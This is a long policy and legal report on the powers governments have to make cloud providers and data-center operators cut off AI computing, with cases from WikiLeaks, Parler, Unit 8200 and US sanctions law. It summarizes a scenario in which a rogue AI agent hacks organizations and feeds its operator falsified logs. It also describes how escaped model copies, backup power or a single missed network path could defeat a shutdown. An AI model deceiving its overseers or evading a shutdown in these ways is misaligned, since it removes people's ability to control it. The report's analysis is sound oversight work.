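# Legal powers to make cloud and data-center operators cut off AI computing in a crisis

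## What a compute cutoff is and who can carry it out

A compute cutoff is the deliberate withdrawal of the processing capacity, or "compute", that an AI system needs to train or operate. Compute is measured in chips or in the calculations they perform. The largest systems need tens of thousands of specialized chips, housed in data centers, and their developers often rent those chips from someone else. A government that wants to stop a system can therefore turn to the owner of the chips as well as the developer. The owner may be able to switch off the chips even if the developer refuses, is slow to act or has lost control of the system.

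A training run is the computation, often lasting weeks or months, that produces a model. If an official decides one evening that a particular run must stop before morning, and the developer rents its machines, the official needs to know whom to call and what each of those people could do.

### From the developer to the utility

At a large campus in Abilene, Texas, different companies fill these positions. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in the research organization's directory of large data centers, OpenAI uses the chips and Oracle owns them but does not run the facility. Cleanview, a tracker of data-center projects, names Crusoe as the developer and operator. Crusoe has investors behind it through a joint venture with the asset manager Blue Owl Capital and a firm named Primary Digital Infrastructure, according to RCR Wireless' *Crusoe secures $11.6bn for OpenAI's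 Stargate DC in Texas*. The site gets electricity from the Texas grid and from on-site gas generation.

The developer's engineers are best placed to identify and stop a training run, but they may not cooperate with the official. They know which job is the training run, which machines it occupies and how far it has got, and they can save its state and end it with an ordinary command.

The next company to call is the cloud provider, which rents out computing over a network. (Renting out raw machines that customers program as they like is called infrastructure as a service.) *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what a provider could do for a regulator. A provider knows who pays, which machines the customer has and for how many hours, and usually how much power and network traffic they use, but it generally cannot read the customer's code or data. It can revoke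 the account, turn off a workload (a computing job or set of jobs) or reduce the capacity available. The paper rates revoking an account "highly feasible" because providers already do it. It says that withdrawing service from a particular model, wherever it runs, was impossible at the time without looking into customers' code or data. A provider can therefore act quickly on an order that names an account or a set of machines, but if the order names only a model, someone first has to find out where the model is.

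Under colocation, the customer owns the machines and rents only space and power for them. The customer therefore has the controls that a cloud provider would otherwise have, and the data-center operator controls only the building, its power and its cooling. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, uses this arrangement in its main scenario. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity at a colocation site. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations and feeds the firm falsified logs, so the firm sees nothing wrong. The original developer cannot help, because its license gives it no operational control over the adapted agent or the hardware. Only the data-center operator is left to cut the agent off, but it may be unwilling or unreachable,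 and a court order to compel it takes time.

The utility is the furthest removed from the computing. It sees only the site's electrical load and can't tell one computing job from another. At Abilene, Epoch AI puts the power capacity of the computing equipment at 824 megawatts. Even the site's name would be a poor guide to what an order should cut off, because Crusoe is also building two data-center buildings and a power plant for Microsoft next door, as Fortune (2026) reported.

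### Five kinds of cutoff

"Shutting it down" can mean at least five things, which differ in who does them and in what they leave running.

| Cutoff | Who can do it | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending the account | Cloud provider | All the customer's work with that provider | Work with other providers |
| Stopping one job | Developer, or a provider that knows which machines to stop | The chosen workload | The customer's other jobs, and a later restart |
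| Throttling capacity | Cloud provider | Part of the computation | The same job, more slowly |
| Cutting the network | Provider, colocation customer or operator, network carriers | Traffic in and out | Computation inside the building |
| Cutting power | Data-center operator, utility | Everything on the circuit, other customers' work included | Anything on backup power |

Throttling is the mildest option. The provider slows a suspicious workload while somebody investigates, which Heim and colleagues compare to a bank holding a transaction for review. Throttling suits doubtful cases better than emergencies.

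Cutting a data center's outside network connections immediately takes a user-facing service offline, but it might barely affect a training run. Heim and colleagues expect large runs to exchange little data with the internet and a great deal among their own machines, so an official who wants to stop training has to cut the links inside the cluster. Colgan and colleagues add that every network path outside the building runs through some private party, and that one missed path is enough to keep a system connected to the outside world.

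Colgan and colleagues put cutting power last in their five escalating responses because it is the least precise and the costliest, and backup generation can defeat it. None of the five guarantees that the system is gone. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), companies can turn off individual servers, but strong AI systems run across many of them.

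### Training, inference and the counting of operations

Developers expect interruptions, so during a training run they save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, to avoid losing all their work if the run fails. A forced stop has the same effect on the run as a failure. The Independent Singapore's *Megaspeed customers may restore AI services within minutes* gives the example of a run that stops on day six when the latest usable checkpoint is from day four, so the team has to repeat two days of training. The team also has to find enough free chips, and moving the training data can take hours or days.

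How much a stop costs the developer depends on how much of the run is already complete. The usual measure of that is a count of operations. An operation is a single calculation, typically the multiplication or addition of two numbers, and the common abbreviation is FLOP, for floating-point operation, after the number format that AI chips use. The total for a run is a product:

operations = chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

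Epoch AI puts the Abilene campus's peak at 2.02 × 10²¹ operations per second, counted on 8-bit numbers (a coarse format that chips process fast), and its capacity at the equivalent of about 1.02 million H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick. One H100 therefore contributes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A hypothetical run on 100,000 H100s for ninety days at 35% of peak would perform about 5.4 × 10²⁶ operations. If the official stopped it on day sixty, about 3.6 × 10²⁶ of them would be done, and a checkpoint would preserve their result. With half as many chips somewhere else, and the same efficiency, the developer would finish the remaining third in sixty days instead of thirty. The cutoff would delay the run, and a later cutoff would delay it less.

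Providers can use the same formula with the share achieved set to 100%. They then need only their billing records, not the customer's code, to calculate the most computing a customer could have done. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. A count of operations measures the size of a job, whereas US export controls rate chips by their total processing performance.

Inference, the running of a finished model to produce answers or actions, is harder to stop permanently than training. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, total about one terabyte for the leading openly published models, so they are easy to copy. Training also leaves copies on many chips, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that every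 copy is gone. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, and he uses this contrast to argue for stopping dangerous models before they exist. Colgan and colleagues, who take no such position in their paper, also find that the sites able to run a system are more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites able to produce it.

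Running one copy of a model takes little compute, but serving a billion people takes an enormous amount. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference and the rest to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A cutoff could therefore cripple a commercial service while doing little about a stolen or escaped copy on a handful of machines. Even a commercial chatbot can return within minutes if it has a working copy at a second provider, according to The Independent Singapore, which cites guidance from Amazon's cloud business.

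A developer may also be unable to cut off a finished model on its own. Cloud companies sometimes serve a developer's model inside their own products, as Microsoft has done with OpenAI's, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* cautions that the developer may then lack operational control over the machines. In that case, the cloud company may be the only party that can carry out an official's order to cut off the model.

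If the system is an agent, which acts through software tools as well as producing text, its actions can also be stopped while the chips keep running. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that a model's output becomes an action only when a conventional program executes it. Revoking that program's passwords or closing its accounts will halt the action whatever the model produces. According to Perez, however, several parties control these points of access, and a stop at one of them may leave the activity running elsewhere.

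### Who holds the machines

Acting through providers is attractive partly because there are so few large ones. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These percentages are estimates because the underlying data miss some chips. Google alone holds around a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, mostly in chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*

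OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist CoreWeave. Epoch AI's median estimates are that OpenAI had the use of 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic 1.19 million. Independent owners could therefore carry out a cutoff of either company's rented machines, though it may take several calls to reach them all.

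Google DeepMind, with an estimated 1.58 million, and Meta's AI laboratory, with about 1 million, are part of the companies that own their chips, so the state has no independent provider to order. An order to Google as a cloud provider would go to the same company that develops the AI. An official who distrusts the developer's account of what is running could not check it against an independent provider's account. Heim and colleagues recognized this problem and argued that a developer should not escape a provider's duties by labeling its usage internal. Such a rule would impose those duties, but there would still be no disinterested company to carry out the order.

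SpaceX trains its own models, owns data centers and now rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google, so a government that asked it to cut off a customer might be asking it to cut off a competitor. Fewer developers could depend on independent data-center operators in the future, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly interested in owning compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

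Dangerous AI systems could also run on computers outside the big owners' control. The 29% of AI compute that those owners don't hold is still a large amount, and a single finished model would need only a tiny part of it. Epoch AI also finds that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the leading laboratories.

### Four legal forms

Knowing who can pull the switch does not settle who may be made to. Governments have four main ways to bring a cutoff about.

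A direction is a binding instruction to a named operator to do something or stop doing it, with whatever penalty the statute provides for refusal. Korea has a general power of this kind. When there is imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, the head of a central government agency can require developers, users and providers of intelligent information services to activate an emergency shutdown, and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread over the whole central government and no body is dedicated to it. In the European Union, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict or withdraw it, with fines for non-compliance of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But "provider" means the company that supplies the model, so the order is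 not addressed to the owner of the rented machines. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stop requirements in only seven. His proposed reforms include an emergency power to order interruption at the infrastructure level.

A designation is an official act that names a person or company and restricts or forbids specified dealings with it. It does not depend on the target's cooperation, because suppliers and providers must stop those dealings or break the law and risk penalties. On November 23, 2026, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, on its Entity List, and sending the company goods covered by US export law now requires a license. The listing restricts Megaspeed's supplies but does not in itself switch off the servers already in place, although The Independent Singapore was soon asking how quickly customers could move if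 their access failed.

Under a licensing system, the government forbids an activity except where it grants permission case by case, often with conditions. A provider that continues without a license or breaks its terms commits a violation, even if no official ordered it to stop. A US export rule of November 2026 gives cloud providers 90 days to apply and to prove that their customers include no restricted entities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*. One provider's executive complained to the Financial Times that nobody knew how to apply. A rule on that timetable can affect who gets compute over several months. When a run must be stopped urgently, a license helps only if it is already in place and has a condition that lets the government suspend the license at once.

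An official can also informally ask a company to cut off computing. The company can legally refuse, though one that depends on the government for contracts or permits may not feel free to. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of its model GPT-5.6, under protest, after an informal government request, but that request was about the release date and OpenAI's machines kept running. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements. An official with a single night to act would probably start with an informal request, because it is the only option that needs no statute or paperwork. If the company refused, the official would have no legal means ready to compel it.

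## Cloud providers that cut off customers themselves: WikiLeaks, Parler and Unit 8200

A cloud provider that agrees to an informal request to cut off a customer may not need a new legal power, because its contract with the customer often already allows it. The contract typically includes an acceptable-use policy, which lists what the customer may not do with the rented machines, and lets the provider suspend an account that breaks the policy. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, relied on its terms of service when it removed the publisher WikiLeaks in December 2010, and on its acceptable-use policy when it suspended the social network Parler in January 2021. Microsoft disabled some of its services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, in September 2025. All three customers used the cloud mainly for hosting or storage, and stopping a large training run would be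 far more expensive. But the same kind of contract covers rented chips, so the cases give some idea of how quickly a provider can act and what the customer can do afterwards.

### WikiLeaks, December 2010

WikiLeaks began publishing from a collection of about 250,000 US diplomatic cables on Sunday, November 28, 2010. Its Swedish host, Bahnhof, came under an online attack the same day, and WikiLeaks moved to Amazon's servers, according to the Associated Press (2010). On Tuesday, staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, chaired by Joe Lieberman, asked Amazon for an explanation. Amazon told them on Wednesday morning that it had stopped hosting the site, Lieberman said in the committee's *AMAZON SEVERS TIES WITH WIKILEAKS*. The site was down for hours, and WikiLeaks went back to a Swedish provider.

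Amazon explained its decision on Thursday in a statement that Boing Boing's *Amazon* (2010) reprints. It cited two promises that customers make under its terms of service, that they control the rights to their content and that the content "will not cause injury to any person or entity." Amazon argued that WikiLeaks did not control the rights to the cables and could not credibly have edited 250,000 documents carefully enough to protect everyone they named. It added that human rights organizations had asked WikiLeaks not to expose activists whom their governments might persecute. Amazon could have learned all of this from the news, without inspecting its own servers.

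Amazon did not have to persuade anyone before it acted, and parts of its argument were weak. Boing Boing pointed out that US copyright law does not protect works of the federal government, so it was unclear whose rights WikiLeaks had infringed. WikiLeaks had also posted only a few hundred of the cables by then, so the size of the whole collection was poor evidence of how carefully it had edited the ones it had posted.

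Amazon denied that a government inquiry had prompted the cutoff. WikiLeaks accused the company of lying (*WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying*, 2010), and Boing Boing doubted that it was a coincidence that Amazon took an interest in the rights to government documents just after a senator's office called. Reitman and Hofmann, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, thought it impossible to know why Amazon had acted. Lieberman had no power to order a company to stop hosting a website, but he called on every other company hosting WikiLeaks to drop it immediately and said he would ask Amazon how it would prevent a repetition. In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *SENATORS PRAISE COMPANIES STANDING UP TO WIKILEAKS, INTIMIDATION*, he and its senior Republican, Susan Collins, later commended the companies that had cut off their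 services.

### Parler, January 2021

The Parler cutoff is better documented because Parler sued. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington recounted the events in *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc* (2021), its ruling refusing to restore Parler's service. Parler presented itself as a conservative alternative to Twitter and removed as few posts as possible. It had signed AWS's customer agreement in June 2018. AWS said it had received reports of posts encouraging violence and had repeatedly raised the problem with Parler over several weeks. On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Trump attacked the US Capitol. On January 9, AWS emailed Parler that it would suspend all services at 11:59 p.m. on January 10, and Parler went offline that night.

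AWS's evidence to the court consisted mostly of posts by Parler's users, and it cited many of them. Rosenblatt and Dolmetsch (2021) reported that some posts threatened Amazon's own staff and delivery drivers, which gave AWS a direct interest in the matter. Parler acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that "potentially encouraged violence" and did not deny that content on its site broke the acceptable-use policy.

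On the morning of January 11, Parler asked a court for a preliminary injunction, which would have made AWS restore the service while the case went ahead. To get one, a plaintiff normally has to show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer harm that money cannot repair, that the balance of fairness favors it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. Judge Barbara Rothstein denied the request on January 21.

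Parler made three claims. It alleged under antitrust law that AWS had acted to help Twitter, which had similar content and kept its service. The judge called the evidence "dwindlingly slight." AWS did not host Twitter's main feed, so it had nothing there to suspend, and an executive swore that to his knowledge the two companies had never discussed Parler. Parler also claimed that AWS had wrongfully interfered with its business. That claim failed at this stage because exercising legal rights in good faith is not improper interference, and Parler could only speculate about a bad motive.

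The contract claim is the most relevant to an AI developer. Parler relied on a clause that lets either side end the agreement if the other commits a serious breach and fails to fix it within 30 days of notice. But the next clause lets AWS terminate immediately whenever it has the right to suspend. AWS can suspend for several reasons, including if it determines that the customer is in breach. The 30-day period therefore did not protect Parler once AWS chose to terminate immediately.

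Parler never disputed the breach, but an AI developer probably would. If a provider said that a training run was dangerous and the developer said it was safe, a court would have to decide how much weight to give the provider's determination, which the ruling does not settle. AWS's standard agreement also lets it suspend a customer whose use poses a security risk to AWS or any third party. That clause looks easier to apply to a dangerous AI system than a ban on objectionable content. However, the largest AI developers negotiate their own contracts, and the terms are mostly confidential.

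Parler said the cutoff threatened it with "extinction" but conceded that damages could compensate for much of the loss. The same would be true for an AI developer that had saved a checkpoint, since much of its loss would be time on rented chips. The judge also refused to make AWS host violent content so soon after the riot. Parler did not bring a free-speech claim, and the judge noted that the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies such as AWS.

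Parler took much longer than WikiLeaks to recover. Ten days after the cutoff it had only a bare web presence, through a Russian-owned service, according to Rosenblatt (2021). According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler*, chief executive John Matze said that the site would be difficult to restore because it had depended so heavily on Amazon's engineering, and that Amazon's action had put off other vendors. The website and app came back in mid-February at SkySilk, a cloud company in Los Angeles, according to MyNorthwest. The outage had lasted about five weeks. Parler had no working copy at a second provider, and an AI developer that has built its software around one provider's chips could be in a similar position.

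Parler dropped the federal case on March 2, 2021, and filed a new one in a Washington state court the same day. It already had a new host, so it now sought money. According to Engadget's *Parler sues Amazon again, this time in Washington state*, Parler argued in the complaint that it needed 30 days to fix a breach or find another host to avoid millions of dollars in damages. The new suit had 15 counts under state and local law, including breach of contract. Amazon moved it to federal court, but Judge Rothstein sent it back in September 2021 because both sides were legally citizens of Delaware and her court therefore had no jurisdiction (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services Inc et al*, 2021). The federal litigation ended without a final judgment on whether AWS had been entitled to cut Parler off.

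### Unit 8200, September 2025

Microsoft acted more slowly and cut off less service. On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Nine days later, Microsoft announced a review by an outside law firm. On September 25, 50 days after the story appeared, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

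Smith cited a rule in Microsoft's standard terms against using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He said the review had not looked at the customer's content, out of respect for its privacy, and had relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. Those records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Usage figures alone do not show what a customer is doing, and in this case that information came from journalists with sources inside the unit. An earlier Microsoft review, announced in May 2025, had found no evidence that the company's technology was being used to harm people in Gaza.

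Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, covering some cloud storage and AI services, but continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. The cutoff was far more precise than the Parler suspension, but it came late. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Dutch data center within days of the August story and, according to intelligence sources, planned to transfer it to AWS. A customer that learns it is under suspicion has time to leave while the provider investigates. A developer could move a finished model even faster, because the model would be far smaller than the unit's data.

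Microsoft acted under pressure from the press, investors and employees who had protested for months against its Israeli contracts. No government asked it to act, as far as anyone has reported, and no sanctions were involved, unlike in its dealings with the International Criminal Court and the Indian refiner Nayara Energy.

### When a request becomes coercion

The WikiLeaks cutoff differs from those of Parler and Unit 8200 because a public official contacted the provider just before it happened. The Constitution did not restrict Amazon's decision if the company made it on its own, but if Lieberman's office forced it, the government had arguably silenced a publisher through a private company. The US Supreme Court has addressed this kind of government pressure in three main cases, all involving speech.

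In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books or punish anyone, but its letters reminded the distributor that it could recommend prosecutions and that the police had its lists. A police officer also visited to ask what he had done about the listed titles. The distributor withdrew the books. Rhode Island argued that he had been free to ignore the advice, but the Supreme Court held that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" and ruled the practice unconstitutional. The case was brought by the books' publishers. In a compute cutoff, the AI developer would be in the publishers' position and the cloud provider in the distributor's.

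The Supreme Court restated the rule in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed New York's financial regulator, which supervises insurers. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that she had met executives of the insurer Lloyd's, pointed out violations of insurance law and indicated that she would be lenient if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously held that this, if true, was unconstitutional. Officials may criticize a group and urge companies to drop it, as forcefully as they like, but they may not threaten to use their powers against those companies in order to punish or suppress the group's speech. An offer of leniency can amount to such a threat. Lower courts consider how the official worded the request, whether she had power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences.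 No single factor is decisive, though the Court observed that a company is more likely to feel threatened by someone with direct power over it.

A plaintiff also needs standing to sue, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably fix. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court dismissed the case for lack of standing, by six votes to three, without deciding whether the officials had acted unlawfully. The platforms had their own rules on misinformation and had begun to enforce them before many of the officials' contacts with them, so the users could not easily show that the government had caused any particular removal. The users also wanted an order against future pressure, so they had to show that officials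 were likely to cause them new harm soon, but the contacts had largely ended by the time of the ruling. Justice Alito, in dissent, thought that at least one user had shown enough to have standing and that the majority was letting officials escape review if they kept their pressure subtle.

These requirements make a provider's acceptable-use policy very useful to an official who wants a customer cut off but would rather not be linked to the decision. If the provider had its own rule covering the customer's conduct, the customer has to prove that the provider would not have enforced it the same way without the official's call. WikiLeaks would have had to overcome Amazon's flat denial that a government inquiry prompted the cutoff.

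### A telephone call about a training run

Suppose a Commerce Department official calls a cloud provider and says that a developer's training run shows signs of dangerous behavior. She describes the evidence and asks the provider to consider suspending the run under its own terms, but mentions no consequence for refusing. Her call is probably persuasion, even if she is insistent.

If she adds that the provider has export licenses waiting at her department and that she would hate to see them delayed, the call looks much more like *Vullo*. The licenses have nothing to do with the danger of the run, she has power over them, and the company would understand what she meant. The case is harder if she does not mention the licenses but both people on the call know that her office decides them. The *Vullo* factors conflict there, and a court would look at the rest of the conversation and at how her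 department had treated companies that refused. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, an executive might hear a threat that an official had not intended.

To win a First Amendment case, the developer would have to show both coercion and that the official was trying to suppress speech. The official would answer that she was trying to stop a dangerous machine, whatever opinions were involved. Courts have also not settled whether training a model counts as speech. Federal appeals courts have given some protection to computer source code, and a developer could argue that choosing what a model is trained to produce is an editorial decision. In 2025, at an early stage of a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. A training run may merit less protection than a chatbot's answers because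 it has no audience yet.

If training is not speech, the developer could still argue that the government had taken away its contractual rights without a hearing. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Supreme Court said that the government can be responsible for a decision that it coerced a private company into making. But in a real emergency, courts let officials act first and hold the hearing promptly afterwards, so this argument would be more likely to shorten a suspension than prevent one.

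The developer could show standing more easily than the users in *Murthy* could, because one provider would have received one call about one customer and stopped that customer's machines within hours. The developer would still have to find out about the call, and the provider might say it had acted under its own terms of service. Even a court order against the official might not restore the developer's access to the chips, because the provider could keep the account suspended.

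The developer would find it hard to get damages from the official. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let people seek damages from individual federal officers for retaliating against their speech. A statute does allow such suits against state officials such as Vullo, but an appeals court held in 2025 that she was immune because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. The developer might do better to sue the provider for breach of contract. Knowing this, a careful provider might ask the official to put the request in writing or come back with an order.

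### Relying on the provider's judgment

Speed is the main argument for leaving cutoffs to providers. AWS removed WikiLeaks about a day after the committee's call and Parler within two days of giving notice, and neither cutoff needed a new statute or court approval. A provider can also act on evidence that would not yet satisfy a court, and it can restore the account the next day if it was wrong. Microsoft disabled only particular subscriptions, which suggests that a provider familiar with a customer's account can stop one activity and leave the rest running. An outside official writing an order would find that hard to do.

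However, the contracts do not specify when a provider must act. AWS's policy forbade "otherwise objectionable" content, which could cover almost anything, and a customer could not have predicted from the policy when AWS would enforce it. AWS had no duty to suspend Parler. An AI developer would face the same uncertainty, and so would a government counting on the provider to step in.

The customer also gets no independent review before the cutoff. Parler got a court hearing three days after it went dark and a ruling a week after that. Cutting a company off before any review is reasonable when its machines are doing something dangerous, but a company that a provider has wrongly accused could lose its users before anyone has checked the accusation.

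The provider's own interests are a bigger problem with AI than they were in these cases. Parler and WikiLeaks were small customers, and AWS could drop them at little cost. A leading AI developer may be one of its provider's largest customers, and the provider may own part of it. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Stopping a run would reduce such a provider's revenue and damage its investment, so it has reasons to accept the developer's assurances. A provider that competes with its customer has a reason to reject those assurances and stop the run.

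Even a provider willing to cut off a customer controls only its own machines, so the customer can move elsewhere. WikiLeaks returned to hosting in Sweden, Parler moved to SkySilk, and Unit 8200 had reportedly moved its data before Microsoft acted. Lieberman seems to have recognized this problem in 2010, when he asked every other host to refuse WikiLeaks, but he could not compel them to.

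## Sanctions that oblige providers to stop serving a customer

Sanctions let a government force providers to drop a customer, a power Senator Joe Lieberman lacked in 2010 when he urged companies to stop hosting WikiLeaks. When the US government puts a foreign company on its main sanctions list, every American cloud provider must stop serving it, whatever their contracts say, or risk a heavy fine. The company therefore can't just switch from Amazon to Microsoft. But US sanctions law deals with threats from abroad, so the government can easily use it against a foreign AI developer but hardly at all against an American one.

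### How a US designation works

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which Congress passed in 1977. To use it, the president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States, and signs an executive order describing whom officials may sanction. When officials at the Treasury or the State Department decide that a person or company fits the description, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) adds the name to its Specially Designated Nationals list.

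The threat does not have to be military. On February 6, 2025, President Trump signed an order declaring an emergency over the International Criminal Court (ICC), the war-crimes court in The Hague. According to OFAC's *International Criminal Court-Related Sanctions Regulations*, he determined that any effort by the court to investigate or prosecute "protected persons", who include Americans and many citizens of allied countries, was a threat of this kind. Courts rarely question a president's judgment about such threats, so they would probably accept an emergency over a foreign AI system. The process can also be quick. OFAC announced the first listing a week after Trump signed the order, and a president can make sanctions start on signing by naming the first targets in an annex.

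Once a name is on the list, Americans must freeze, or "block", any property they hold in which the listed person has an interest, and they may not provide that person with money, goods or services. IEEPA gives the president this power only over property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. OFAC defines "property" and "interest" broadly enough to cover a contract for computing time. A cloud provider therefore has to suspend the account and report what it holds to OFAC. It would probably have to freeze the customer's stored files too, so a listed developer could lose access to its checkpoints as well as to the chips. OFAC normally gives its targets no warning, whereas Unit 8200 had weeks to move its data while Microsoft investigated.

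The sanctions also cover any unlisted company in which blocked persons together own 50% or more. For example, the U.S. Treasury Department described Igor Knyazev as a 33% owner of Aeza Group, a Russian hosting company, and its chief executive owned another 33%, according to Cybersecurity Help's *US sanctions Russian bulletproof hosting for supporting cybercrime*. OFAC listed both men, so their combined 66% would have brought Aeza under sanctions even if OFAC had not named it. By contrast, the Russian oil company Rosneft's 49.13% stake in the Indian refiner Nayara Energy did not bring Nayara under US sanctions when the United States listed Rosneft in October 2025. A provider can apply the rule only if it knows who owns its customers.

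Civil liability is strict, so a provider can owe a penalty even if it did not know that its customer was on the list. In 2025 the maximum penalty for each violation was the greater of about $378,000 or twice the value of the transaction. On a contract for a large cluster of AI chips, twice the value could be billions of dollars. People who break the rules willfully can go to prison for up to 20 years. OFAC does, however, take a provider's precautions into account. In guidance on Iran, OFAC (2024) tells cloud providers that for some permitted services they need not identify the ultimate user, as long as they check the information they have in the ordinary course of business.

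OFAC can soften a designation with a general license, a published permission for anyone who meets its terms. Many of these licenses give companies about a month to wind down their dealings. After the United States listed more ICC officials on August 18, 2026, OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026) allowed wind-down transactions until September 17. OFAC does not have to issue such a license. In an AI emergency, it could forbid computation at once and still let the provider store the developer's checkpoints. It can also withdraw a license. In August 2026, it suspended five licenses for Iran and gave people until September 8 to finish, according to Mondaq's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026).

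A company can also apply for a specific license, but that can take a long time. GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, cut off users in Iran in 2019 (Ortiz Freuler, 2025, *'Kill Switch Shield' and the Recurring Erosion of Trust in US Tech*). In January 2021, it announced a license to restore their access.

### Whether computing counts as information

IEEPA does not let the president regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. Congress added this exemption in 1988 to protect books, films and records, and in 1994 extended it to any format or medium. A developer could argue that a model is information and that a ban on hosting it indirectly regulates it.

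The argument succeeded in 2020 for the video app TikTok. President Trump had used IEEPA against the app, and the Commerce Department had barred American companies from providing it with services, including internet hosting. Two federal judges blocked the ban because it probably violated the exemption. The government had said it was regulating business transactions, but stopping those transactions would also have stopped users' videos. The government later revoked the order, so no appeals court settled the question.

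The case for exempting a training run is weaker, because OFAC's regulations exclude materials that are not "fully created and in existence" when the transaction takes place, and an unfinished model does not meet that test. Inference is less clear. A chatbot produces its answers on request, but TikTok's users had not yet made most of the videos that the ban would have blocked either. The developer would have the strongest case if the provider were only storing and distributing a finished model that the public could already download.

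OFAC has generally acted as though cloud services need its permission. OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024) authorize cloud services that support internet communications or "any other transactions authorized or exempt". If the exemption automatically covered cloud services that support an exempt transaction, OFAC would have little need to authorize them. A court might disagree with OFAC, but a provider facing strict liability would probably cut off the customer and let the developer bring the case.

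### Restrictions on Russia and on criminal hosts

Sanctions can also forbid a kind of service to a whole country. In June 2024, OFAC barred Americans from providing certain computing services to anyone in Russia, starting that September. According to TURBOFAC's *OFAC FAQ (Current) # 1187* (2024), the ban covers IT consultancy and design, as well as support and cloud services for enterprise management software (used for tasks such as accounting and payroll) and for design and manufacturing software. A provider has to find its customers in Russia and withdraw the banned services from them, unless an exception applies, such as the one for Russian subsidiaries of American companies.

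However, the ban does not cover every use of a rented server. A 2022 OFAC license permits email, videoconferencing, web hosting and similar services for Russia, as Mondaq's *U.S. Issues Telecommunications & Internet Communications General License For Russia* explains. Raw AI chips are not on the June 2024 list. To stop a Russian training run, OFAC would have to sanction the developer or widen the ban, or the Commerce Department could use its export rules on remote access to chips.

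The European Union has gone further, banning IT consultancy for Russian companies in 2022 and enterprise and industrial-design software in 2023. In October 2025 it added AI services, high-performance computing and quantum computing. A European provider therefore has to refuse a Russian customer the computing itself, whatever software the customer wants to run. The bans apply to companies incorporated in the EU and to business done there, so an American provider's Irish subsidiary has to comply even where US law would allow the service.

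Sanctions on hosting companies work differently, because the target runs its own machines. In July 2025, OFAC listed Aeza for renting servers to cybercriminals. American companies had to stop selling it network connections, internet addresses, hardware and payment services, but its servers in Russia could keep running. Aeza then moved part of its operations to Hypercore, a British company that OFAC listed in November. The United States, Britain and Australia jointly sanctioned Zservers, another Russian host, in February 2025, but it was Dutch police who took 127 of its servers offline, by seizing them in Amsterdam.

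In May 2025, OFAC put Funnull, a company in the Philippines, on its sanctions list. The Treasury said that Funnull bought internet addresses in bulk from major cloud companies and resold them to people running fraudulent investment websites. American providers had to close its accounts. Such accounts are hard to find if the customer uses false names or buys through resellers, because the list gives a company's name and aliases but not its cloud accounts. A dangerous AI developer could hide in the same way, though this would be much harder for a customer renting tens of thousands of chips than for one buying addresses.

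### The prosecutor's email account

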